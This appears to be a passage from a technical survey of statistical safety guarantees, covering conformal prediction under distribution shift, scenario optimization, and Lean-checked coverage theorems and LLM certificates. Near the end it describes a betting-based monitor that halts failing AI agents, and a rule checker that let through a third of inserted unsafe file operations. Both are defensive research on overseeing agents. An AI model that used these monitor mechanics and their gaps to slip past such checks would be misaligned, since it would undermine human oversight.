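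If the runs are independent, the number of violations has a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper confidence limit on the true violation rate. With four violations in 99 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 9%. With no violations, the limit is about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the engineer needs 59 runs without a violation, as in the test of a perception contract, or 181 runs with at most four. Sequential tests can need fewer runs because they stop once the evidence is clear.

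Conformal prediction can also give a bound that holds with a stated confidence, but the number of runs required depends on the formula. One simple version in the survey raises the required quantile by √(ln(1/β)/2n), where n is the number of runs and β is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set for which the bound fails. For α = β = 0.05, this formula gives an infinite threshold unless there are more than 600 runs, while the exact Beta calculation needs only 59 runs to give a finite one.

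Scenario optimization serves a different purpose, which is to choose a design under uncertainty. The engineer samples m possible conditions and finds the cheapest design that works in all of them, perhaps after discarding r of the most demanding ones. If the design has d adjustable variables, the average probability that it fails in a new condition is at most

(r + d)/(m + 1).

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimization. The only variable is the threshold, which is minimized subject to being at least as large as every score that has not been discarded. Discarding the four largest of 99 scores bounds the probability that a new score exceeds the threshold at (4 + 1)/100 = 5%, the same as in the robot example. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) formulates the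 threshold in the same way.

Scenario theory also limits the chance that a particular sample gives a design with a failure probability above ε. For the problems that O'Sullivan and colleagues analyse, this chance is at most

Σ C(m, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r + d − 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m samples. For 99 scores, four discards and ε = 0.05, it is about 44%, in agreement with the Beta distribution. The table gives the smallest samples for a 5% failure limit when there are no violations or discards.

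| Method | Samples for 5% on average | Samples for 5% with 95% confidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal bound on the margin | 19 | 59 | exchangeable runs for the average, independent runs for the confidence |
| Binomial limit on violations | not its usual form | 59 | independent runs |
| Scenario optimization, 10 variables | 199 | 311 | independent samples and a convex problem |

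The standard results for scenario optimization assume a convex problem, in which any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Researchers have extended the method to nonconvex problems.

The numbers in the last row are larger because that method uses the same samples to choose a design and to certify it. Conformal prediction checks a finished design on fresh samples, so the number of samples it needs doesn't grow with the number of design variables. But the engineer can't know in advance that the design will pass. Lindemann and colleagues say experiments suggest that optimizing first and calibrating afterwards uses data more efficiently, but they call for more detailed comparisons.

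### Large systems and rare failures

The main advantage of statistical checks is that they treat the system as a black box. They require only runs of the system, not its weights or equations, so cameras, large neural networks and random sensor noise pose no special difficulty. A formal verifier has to account for the network again at every time step, and its approximation errors accumulate. Lindemann and colleagues note that formal proofs have succeeded for smaller problems, including autonomous race cars, emergency braking and aircraft collision avoidance, but remain of limited use for complex real systems. Testing the actual software of a complex system may be more informative than proving something about a heavily simplified model.

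Even a very large sample cannot replace a proof if the specification must hold for every input. As with the sampled surrogates, an attacker can look for inputs that the sample missed, and the result holds only for the distribution the engineer sampled from.

Very rare failures are a problem even without an attacker, because a conformal bound needs many runs to show that failures are that rare. Statistical model checking has methods that need fewer runs. One of them, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change when estimating their true probability. But the correction requires knowing how the change affects the probability of each run, which may be impossible with a black-box system.

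The margins don't remove this limit. If the smallest margin in 999 runs is 0.3 metres, a new run has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller margin, but that run could still end in a collision.

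## What happens when the data change after calibration

Suppose the engineer calibrates the braking network in July and people still drive the car in January. The proof that the network's output lies between 0 and 2 still holds, but if wet roads are more common and the network predicts stops on them badly, the 3-metre margin could cover far fewer than 90% of stops. The driver would get no warning, because the intervals look the same as they did in July.

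A difference between the calibration data and later data is called distribution shift. Its effect on each guarantee depends on what changed:

| Change | Proof about the network | Conformal interval |
|---|---|---|
| More wet roads, readings still in the region | still applies | may lose coverage |
| More readings outside the region | true, but applies to fewer stops | may lose coverage |
| New tyres | still applies | needs new calibration stops |
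| New controller, same network | still applies, but a proof about the whole car needs redoing | needs runs with the new controller |
| Retrained or compressed network | needs redoing | needs redoing |

A safety proof that assumes a conformal error bound is still valid after the data shift, but the errors may stay within the bound in fewer than 95% of runs.

### Giving some old stops more weight

Suppose the engineer has 40 recorded stops, 30 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones, from a season when 75% of all stops were on dry roads. In winter, only 25% are on dry roads. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this change by giving each recorded stop a weight w(x). This weight is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the stop's input is now divided by how common it was during calibration. A dry stop gets a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and a wet stop gets 0.75/0.25 = 3.

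For a new input x, the threshold is the smallest recorded error t for which

(weight of recorded stops with errors up to t) / (weight of all recorded stops + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The w(x) in the denominator replaces the "+1" of the ordinary formula. If no t is large enough, the threshold is infinite.

Suppose the four largest errors are 7, 6, 5 and 4.5 metres, all on wet roads. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the margin at the 37th smallest error, 4.5 metres. Three of the ten wet stops have larger errors. If those ten stops are typical, the margin is too small for 30% of wet stops and about 22% of all winter stops.

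The 40 recorded stops have a total weight of 30/3 + 10 × 3 = 40. A new wet stop raises the total to 43, so the stops within the margin need a combined weight of at least 38.7. Leaving out the stop with the largest error would reduce their weight to 37, so the margin has to cover that error and is 7 metres. For a new dry stop, the required weight is only 36.3, so the margin doesn't have to cover the largest error and is 6 metres.

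The proof changes one step of the rank argument. If we see all 41 stops but don't know which one is new, we can no longer assume that each is equally likely to be the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that each stop's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the weighted threshold restores 90% coverage.

Uneven weights make the data less informative. A common measure is the effective sample size,

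(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 40² / (30/9 + 10 × 9) ≈ 17.

The 40 stops are therefore worth roughly 17 equally weighted ones, because ten of them carry three quarters of the weight.

The guarantee requires independent stops and a known likelihood ratio. Stopping distance must also depend on speed and wetness in the same way as it did during calibration. New tyres would change that relationship. Every kind of input that occurs now must also have been possible during calibration. For example, summer stops cannot be weighted to represent icy roads that first appear in January.

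Separate thresholds for dry and wet roads would be simpler here. They keep their coverage for any mixture of the two, as long as conditions within each group stay the same. Weighting is more useful when the inputs change in ways that a few groups can't describe.

In practice the engineer usually has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs to tell them apart. If it gives an input probability h of being new, the weight is h/(1 − h). This requires new readings of speed and wetness but no new measured stops. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove that errors in the estimate lower the guarantee to

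coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where Q is the real new distribution and Q̂ is the one that the estimated weights imply. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

### One margin for every nearby distribution

An engineer who doesn't know how the roads will change can use a stricter threshold that covers every distribution within a stated distance ε of the calibration distribution. Lindemann and colleagues describe a version for f-divergences, a family of distances that each use a different function f. If the threshold has coverage c on the calibration distribution, the lowest coverage it can have on any distribution within ε is

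g(c) = smallest z for which c·f(z/c) + (1 − c)·f((1 − z)/(1 − c)) ≤ ε.

The engineer then picks a c for which g(c) is at least 1 − α. For total variation, f(t) = |t − 1|/2 and the formula reduces to g(c) = c − ε. To keep 90% coverage with ε = 0.05, the engineer calibrates at 95%, which takes at least 19 stops instead of 9.

This method works only for small shifts. Going from 75% to 25% dry roads gives a total variation distance of 0.5 between the input distributions. Unless the engineer knows that the distribution of errors moved much less than that, the method needs a calibration level above 100%, which makes the margin infinite. Weighting gave 6 or 7 metres for the same shift because it used the direction of the change as well as its size. The engineer also can't determine ε for winter from the summer data.

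### Adjusting after each miss

Online methods don't need to know the shift, but they need the true answer after each prediction. A common rule changes the miss rate used for the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ and so widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly.

Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a version that adjusts the threshold itself, qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α). With α = 0.1 and η = 1 metre, each miss adds 90 centimetres to the margin and each hit removes 10. If no error can exceed B, the share of misses in the first T predictions differs from α by at most

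(B + η)/(ηT).

With errors of at most 20 metres and 1,000 stops, the bound is 0.021, so between 7.9% and 12.1% of the intervals miss. The bound doesn't rely on probability and holds even if an adversary picks every stop. The margin can't drift far, because it shrinks when it is above 20 metres, where intervals never miss, and grows when it is below zero, where they always miss. Its net change equals η times the difference between the number of misses and αT, so that difference can't grow large either.

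However, the bound does not apply to any single interval. Even when the data never change, Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a fixed step size makes the coverage swing between nearly 0% and nearly 100% infinitely often. Steps that shrink over time can prevent this, but they make the method slower to react to a late change.

A long-run average is also a poor premise for a safety proof, because the proof needs the error bound to hold throughout the current run. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) obtains long-run safety only for policies that are "eventually safe", meaning that after enough errors they can return to a situation with smaller prediction errors. A car may be able to do this by slowing down, but it may not be able to if it is already sliding on ice.

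### When the controller changes its own data

The weather changes regardless of what the car does, but a new controller can also shift the data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. It creates a circular problem if the engineer builds the conformal margin into the controller, because changing the margin changes the controller, which changes the errors used to compute the margin.

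*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. A robot is at distance x from a wall. In its model, a command u changes the distance at rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so positive commands move the robot towards the wall. The old controller always sends −0.3, so the robot moves away from the wall in every run, although the model predicts that it will move closer.

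The model's error in these runs is (2 + x) × 0.3, and a 90% bound on its largest value over two seconds is about 1.34. The new controller must keep the robot safe in the model for any error up to 1.34, so near the wall it sends a command of about +1.34, which in the model pushes the robot strongly away. The real robot hits the wall in every run. The error grows with the size of the command, so it exceeds 1.34 every time. The calibration was correct for the old controller, but that controller's runs contained no positive commands.

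### A fixed world model under new policies

Mittal and Gupta measured the effect of such changes on a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will record after a given action. They used a published model, which they kept fixed throughout, and 192 recorded steps of a real Franka robot arm picking, pushing and folding objects. The score was the difference between the predicted and actual image features.

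Resampling the recorded steps imitated a change of policy. The calibration samples favoured small arm movements and the test samples favoured large ones, and a parameter λ set the strength of this contrast. Larger movements are harder to predict (the correlation between movement size and error is 0.80). Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, with a target coverage of 90%. The last three columns show results for weights estimated with a classifier.

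| λ | Total variation distance | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage | Effective sample size | Radius of prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 | 1.183 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 | 1.241 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 | 1.274 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 | 1.281 |

Without weighting, coverage fell to 55%. Weighting restored it with sets only 8% wider. The unweighted sets narrowed as the task became harder, from 1.182 to 1.001 at λ = 1, because the calibration samples contained more and more easy movements.

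At λ = 1.5 the exact weights range from 0.05 to 20. Practitioners often cap large weights so that a few examples don't dominate. Capping them at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer match the distribution the robot faces.

The experiment was favourable to weighting. The classifier received the very quantity that defined the shift, and every test step came from the same 192 as the calibration steps. A really new policy can reach states that the old one never visited. The required weight for a state and action is also a product of two ratios:

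w = (how often the new policy reaches the state / how often the old one did) × (chance that the new policy picks the action there / chance that the old one did).

The second ratio is easy to compute if both policies are known, but estimating the first usually requires data from the new policy. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. For a whole run, the weight is the product of the action ratios, so if the new policy is twice as likely to pick each of ten actions, the run's weight is 1,024.

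### Limiting how far each update can move the data

Instead of estimating the shift, an engineer can bound it in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for a car among pedestrians who react to it. The car keeps a safety radius r around each pedestrian's predicted position. After a batch of runs, the method computes a conformal threshold q from the latest errors and chooses the next radius so that

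r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

The last term allows for how much the pedestrians' paths could change in response to the new plan. κ is the plan's sensitivity to the radius multiplied by the pedestrians' sensitivity to the plan. If q is below the old radius, the smallest solution is (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation with five other quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres rather than 1.31. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

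The simulated pedestrian steps away when the car comes near, but the car's predictor ignores this reaction. While the car stays far away, the predictions look accurate. Setting the next radius to q, without the extra term, brought the car closer. The pedestrian then reacted, and in the early rounds almost none of the observed paths stayed within the radius. With the extra term, coverage stayed at its 90% target.

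The 2026 work applies the same idea to errors in a robot's own motion model. In a maze with 17 obstacles and a 90% coverage target, the margin covered 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with plain recalibration and 99.8% with the shift term. The robot avoided every obstacle with all three methods, including the two that missed the target. The shift term appears to have been larger than necessary, since it raised coverage well above 90%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several rival methods guarantee only long-run average coverage or eventual convergence, not coverage after each update.

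A verifier can help with distribution shift once the engineer has described the possible change. It can compute the worst effect of that change, such as how far a network's output can move if a sensor drifts by up to 0.1, or how much a controller's commands change with a new margin. It can also compute which states a new controller could reach, so the engineer can check whether the calibration runs included them. But it can't determine how strongly pedestrians react to a car or whether next winter will bring ice. Estimating κ from data adds its own chance of error, and the theoretical bound grows exponentially with the length of the run.

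### Feedback too strong for any guarantee

No method works under some kinds of feedback. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study systems in which people retrain a model until it best fits the data its own use produces. They define the feedback strength L as the largest shift in the data, measured in total variation, per unit of change in the model.

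In their example, a bank lends to applicants above a cut-off score. Moving the cut-off affects only the applicants between its old and new positions. If a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by λ, and each unit of score contains at most a share B of applicants, then L is at most λB.

When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². An L of 0.5 requires about four times as much data as no feedback (L = 0), and an L of 0.9 requires about a hundred times as much. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage for every such system without sometimes returning a set that contains every label.

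To see why, suppose the real repayment rate is always slightly above the rate the bank predicts, or always slightly below it. Retraining drives the prediction towards 100% in the first case and towards 0% in the second. If the gap is small enough, the bank can't tell from its data which case it is in, so a set that is safe in both cases must contain both "repays" and "defaults". A particular system with strong feedback may still behave well, but the bank would need to know more about it than L to confirm this.

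### Detecting a change and recalibrating

Checking whether each reading lies in the verified region doesn't require measured stops, but it can't detect a shift in the data that stays inside the region. For example, readings from a wet winter road or a car with worn tyres still pass.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that can detect such shifts from the errors. Each new stop gets a conformal p-value, which is small if its error is among the largest so far. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each stop by a factor such as 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. While the stops are exchangeable, the stake doesn't grow on average, and an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, however long the test runs. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the stake from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm.

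This limits false alarms but not missed changes. Suppose the engineer instead checks 20 new stops and raises an alarm if the margin fails for at least five. If coverage is still 90%, the false-alarm rate is 4.3%. But if coverage has fallen to 80%, the check misses the drop 63% of the time. A detector's miss rate also depends on the kind of change, so a rate measured on simulated rain doesn't apply to worn tyres.

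After an alarm, the engineer needs fresh stops from the new conditions, and must keep any used for retraining out of the calibration set.

Frequent recalibration carries its own risk, because any new calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. If an engineer recalibrates every month with 19 new stops, there is about a 65% chance that true coverage will be below 80% in at least one month of a year, even if the roads never change.

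## Proof assistants, language models and machine-checked coverage theorems

Some published coverage theorems contain mistakes, including Gendler and colleagues' result on minimum coverage under attack and the theorem in *Bridging Dimensions*. Proof assistants such as Lean can catch these errors. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel only checks finished proofs, so the author's reliability doesn't matter, whereas a neural network verifier has to find a proof itself, and a bug in its search can produce a false one.

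Lean has three standard axioms. An author can add others or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean treats as proved. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on "sorry". Someone must still judge whether the theorem's statement means what its author intended and whether the added axioms are true.

The engineer could use Lean to prove that the braking software picks the 18th smallest of 19 errors. Proving that the next stop takes at most 13 metres would need an axiom about brakes and roads, and Lean would accept that axiom whether or not it was true.

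### Why "this answer is true" is hard to prove

The same difficulty arises with language models. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes semantic verification, which would show that an answer is factually correct, from computational verification, which shows that an output obeys a stated rule. Proving that a diagnosis is correct would require a formal description of medicine and of the patient, but the numbers the software recorded are enough to prove that "contradicted claims make up at most 10% of this answer".

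Mathematics should be the easiest case because Lean can express the claim that a mathematical answer is correct, but someone has to translate the question into Lean first. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 378 short-answer problems. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, a second model of the same size translated the most common answers into Lean, and software searched for proofs. The software proved at least one answer for 28% of the problems.

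Only about 43% of the proved statements captured the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one proved statement was that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but has nothing to do with the question. The 43% is a rough estimate because one person checked 45 examples, with only six from each of the two largest categories of proofs.

The most common proved answer was correct 96% of the time when proved answers made up at least three quarters of the 32 solutions. When they made up less than a quarter, it was correct only 20% of the time, although that figure comes from about ten problems.

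### One company's certificate design

Koomullil's paper, from May 2026, sets out a design by the company Ascendr that keeps the language model outside the proved part. Lean checks the structured steps around it. For an answer based on retrieved documents, the process is:

1. A second call to a language model splits the answer into separate claims, each with a weight.
2. Another model scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim.
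3. Ordinary software compares the scores with fixed thresholds and labels each claim supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither).
4. The software releases the answer only if the supported claims have enough weight and the contradicted and contested ones have little enough.

Lean checks the third and fourth steps. The proof assumes the first two are correct, using named assumptions that the split is faithful and the scores are right. The theorem about the fourth step is true almost by definition, because the certificate defines "released" as meeting the two weight conditions. Its practical value depends on the model that scores the passages.

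Koomullil gives a hypothetical medical answer as an example. The diagnosis (weight 3), the recommended drug (2) and the dose frequency (1) are supported. The claim that the patient has no relevant allergy (1.5) is contradicted, and the follow-up schedule (0.5) is unknown. Contradicted claims make up 1.5/8, or about 19%, of the weight, so a 10% limit would block the answer.

Another part of the design keeps the group of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule, instead of withholding everything. It drops the allergy claim and the follow-up schedule. It also drops the drug, because one rule requires a supported allergy check before anyone orders it. The remaining answer gives a diagnosis and a dose frequency but doesn't name the drug. This still satisfies every rule, because no rule links the frequency to the drug.

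Lean has checked only some of the design. In the table, "specified" means that Koomullil has written the statement precisely but Lean has not checked a proof of it.

| Part | Status | Assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or blocking an answer | checked | the claims and support scores are right |
| Limit on how much rewording a text changes its similarity to a document | checked | the rewordings keep the meaning, and two standard facts of algebra |
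| Rules for an agent's actions | checked | none |
| Keeping the heaviest permitted group of claims | checked | none beyond the chosen rules |
| Limit on disturbances across a whole pipeline | checked for two steps, specified for more | none beyond those of each step |
| Summary card attached to each response | specified | those of the parts it summarizes |

Calibration is also an assumption. One axiom is that a model's confidence in a reasoning step never exceeds the real probability that the step is correct. Lean can't prove this, so the design requires the operator to support it with test data. An auditor can at least check the list of axioms and see that the certificate depends on it.

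Koomullil tested the first part on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, after inserting contradictions into some of the material. The system caught every inserted contradiction and blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. The test met all six stated targets, but this was the fifth version of the protocol, and Koomullil had rewritten two targets after measurements showed the data could not satisfy the original ones. The test evaluates the scoring model and the thresholds, not the Lean proof, which would be equally valid if the scores were wrong. The system would still pass a wrong answer that agrees with a false document.

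The test of agent actions shows this limit more clearly. Its proofs use no axioms, yet the system blocked only 67% of the unsafe file operations that Koomullil inserted, against a target of 95%. The rest got through because the human-written conditions didn't rule them out. The system blocked no harmless operations. A list of forbidden patterns blocked only 28% of the unsafe ones.

### Confidence without labelled data

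Koomullil also conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores calibrated without outside labelled data or some other assumption about the world. The informal argument is that such a system has access only to its own outputs. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence in each answer, and that 900 of the answers are right in one possible world but only 500 in another. If the model's inputs and computations are identical in both worlds, it produces the same proofs in both, so any proof that its scores are calibrated would have a false conclusion in the second world.

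This makes the conjecture plausible, but Koomullil has not proved it. A proof needs an exact definition of what the system can observe. For instance, a program that answers arithmetic questions can check its own answers, and Koomullil's wording excludes systems with that kind of access to the truth.

### Conformal sets of sampled answers

Conformal methods supply the labelled data. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) have a language model write several answers to each question, and they keep those that score well enough. The scoring model, which they call a "verifier", is another neural network that estimates whether an answer is right but does not prove it.

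Lower verifier scores are better. Suppose a model gives three answers to a sum, 18, 20 and 24, and the verifier scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 keeps 18 and 20. The correct answer to each calibration question is known, and the question's nonconformity score is the lowest verifier score among the model's correct answers. The set for a new question contains at least one correct answer exactly when that question's nonconformity score is at or below the threshold.

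A single threshold tends to fail on hard questions, so Ye and colleagues use the method of Gibbs and colleagues to vary the threshold with features of the question. If the questions are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α on average. This also holds for weighted averages, provided the weights are a non-negative combination of the chosen features.

Llama-3-8B wrote five answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The features were a measure of difficulty and its square, and the target was 95%.

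| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One conformal threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold without conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Varying conformal threshold, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Varying conformal threshold, full sets, stricter target | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

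The varying threshold clearly helped the hardest questions compared with a single conformal threshold. But returning only the top-ranked answer exceeded the target, and it was only about two percentage points worse than the varying threshold in the worst group. The uncorrected threshold did about as well as the conformal ones, so most of the gain came from learning which questions are hard. The worst group remained well below 95% in every case. This is consistent with the theorem, because those five groups are not among the weightings it covers.

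The theorem's guarantee also doesn't apply to the shortened sets. They leave out accepted answers that the model wrote after the best-scoring one, and one of those may be the only correct answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the shortened sets reached 76.2% coverage against a target of 80%, while the full sets reached 80.1%. At lower targets the method sometimes returns no answer, which counts as a miss, so coverage is higher among the answered questions than overall.

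No threshold can put a correct answer in the prediction set if every sampled answer is wrong. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 256 solutions per problem from a language model with 1 billion parameters. For 9.6% of the problems, none of the solutions was correct, so even returning all 256 would give only 90.4% coverage.

In that paper, "verification" means checking whether a candidate answer is correct, which can be the most demanding part of calibration. The method returns the top few candidates, and calibration determines how many are needed. Suppose the target requires a correct candidate for four of five calibration questions. The first correct candidate is at position 1, 2, 2 and 2 for four of the questions, and the search for the fifth takes ten checks. Completing all five searches takes 17 checks. Checking the first candidate for every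 question, then the second wherever the first was wrong, takes nine checks and is enough to set the threshold at two candidates. In the main experiments, this order needed 15–82% fewer checks than completing the searches one question at a time and produced identical prediction sets.

### Abstaining when the evidence is thin

The mathematics system by Bourigault and colleagues, which used Lean as a judge, can also abstain. It accepts a proved answer only when enough of the 32 solutions have proved answers. They use the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the error rate among accepted answers, aiming for at most 15% at 95% confidence. Unlike marginal coverage, this bound applies to the answers people see.

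No rule can pass without enough calibration data. The system compares 125 acceptance rules, and correcting for all of them by the union bound leaves each an error allowance of 0.05/125 = 0.0004. Even a rule with no mistakes then needs 49 accepted calibration problems, because 0.85⁴⁹ is the first power of 0.85 below 0.0004. The system accepted only about a fifth of the 151 calibration problems, roughly 32, so it never certified a rule in 20 random splits of the data. Choosing the rule on separate problems first reduces the minimum to 19, and the system then certified a rule in 12 of the 20 splits.

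Replacing the translation model with one trained for Lean raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. Even the stricter procedure then succeeded in 17 splits, answering about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. But the most common of the 32 answers was right 91% of the time without Lean. A simple rule that abstained when confidence was low answered 89% of problems with 97% accuracy. On these problems, Lean added little to what agreement among the solutions already provided.

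### Checking coverage theorems in Lean

The theorems of conformal prediction are ordinary mathematics that Lean can check, although Kekatos and colleagues treat conformal prediction as a boundary case among formal methods. In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check part of a theory published in October 2026. The theory concerns decisions made in stages, such as setting stock levels along a supply chain, where each stage is calibrated only on the cases that met the earlier limits. If each of two stages covers 90% of the cases that reach it, the two together cover 81%.

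The method uses new calibration cases at every stage. In one example, Yang and colleagues show what happens when the same 40 cases are reused for two stages. Each stage should cover half the cases that reach it, for a total of 25%, but the actual total is 10/41, or 24.4%. Reuse breaks exchangeability because the calibration case that sets the first threshold always meets it and reaches the second stage, while a new case might not.

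Lean checked some claims completely and others only as "if … then" statements, in which the probabilistic steps are named hypotheses.

| Claim | What Lean checked | What Lean took as a hypothesis or left to a paper proof |
|---|---|---|
| Stock is sufficient at every stage exactly when no customer order is delayed | the whole claim | nothing |
| Total coverage is at least the product of the stage targets | the calculation with ranks and products | the remaining cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the chain rule of probability |
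| The distribution of true coverage is the same for all continuous scores | when a threshold is finite | that the distribution is the same |
| Reusing the 40 cases gives 10/41 | the calculation | the scores are exchangeable and distinct |

The second row matters most because Lean did not check its exchangeability step, which reusing data breaks. Yang and colleagues prove that step on paper, and they say that their paper is not fully formally verified. Similarly, Mittal and Gupta checked versions of their world-model results for distributions with finitely many outcomes, but took a key inequality for weighted conformal prediction from earlier work.

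Lean can handle this kind of probability theory. *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) proves that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew independently from it. The work took three months and more than 42,000 lines, with extensive help from Claude and GPT models. The missing steps in the coverage theory can therefore probably be formalized with enough effort.

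Writing a proof in Lean can also reveal hidden conditions. For one result, *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, lists five hypotheses that textbooks typically leave out. Lean would have exposed the gap in *Bridging Dimensions*, because a bound for one random start doesn't imply a bound for every start. It might not have caught the problem with the noise-based method RSCP, because that problem is in the software's estimate of an average, not in the theorem.

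A complete proof can still prove the wrong statement. To guard against one form of this error, *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states its theorems in Lean separately from their proofs, and a tool checks that the proofs neither weaken the theorems nor add assumptions. A person still has to compare the Lean theorems with the ones in the paper.

Their theorems concern a monitor that stops AI agents likely to fail. The monitor learns simple warning signs, such as a repeated action followed by an error, and multiplies a stake at each step by

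exp(λX)/(1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if a warning sign appears and 0 otherwise, p is a reference rate of warnings, and λ sets the size of the bet. With p = 0.2 and exp(λ) = 4, a warning multiplies the stake by 2.5 and a quiet step by 0.625. If the monitor acts at a stake of 20, four warnings in a row are enough, once the run is long enough for it to intervene.

On software repair tasks, the monitor cut the text that the agent read and wrote by 34%. The share of delivered results that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the monitor wrongly stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. That error rate is uncertain because it could come from as few as 22 such runs, 3 of them stopped.

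Chen and colleagues use the same runs to learn the warning signs and to calibrate the monitor, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction requires separate runs for the two steps. Their theorem allows this reuse if leaving out one run barely changes the result. It also assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable within each of two groups, those that need intervention and those that don't.

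### What Lean cannot check about the data

A coverage theorem in Lean has the form "if the examples are exchangeable, then coverage is at least 90%". Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the condition. If the roads change after calibration, the theorem is still true, but its condition may not be met. Adding "these stops are exchangeable" as an axiom would still let Lean derive the 90% bound, but the result would be only as reliable as the axiom.

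Random draws from one logbook meet the condition by design. Nobody can draw at random from future stops, so for those the engineer has to rely on knowledge of the roads and on continued checks.

Even results that allow for changing data may not cover future observations. FormalSLT, a Lean library of theorems about machine learning, includes bounds for predictors evaluated repeatedly as data arrive. One example bounds a predictor's average squared error at about 0.073 over 8,224 recorded observations. The theorem covers the average risk along that recorded sequence, not the risk on later observations.
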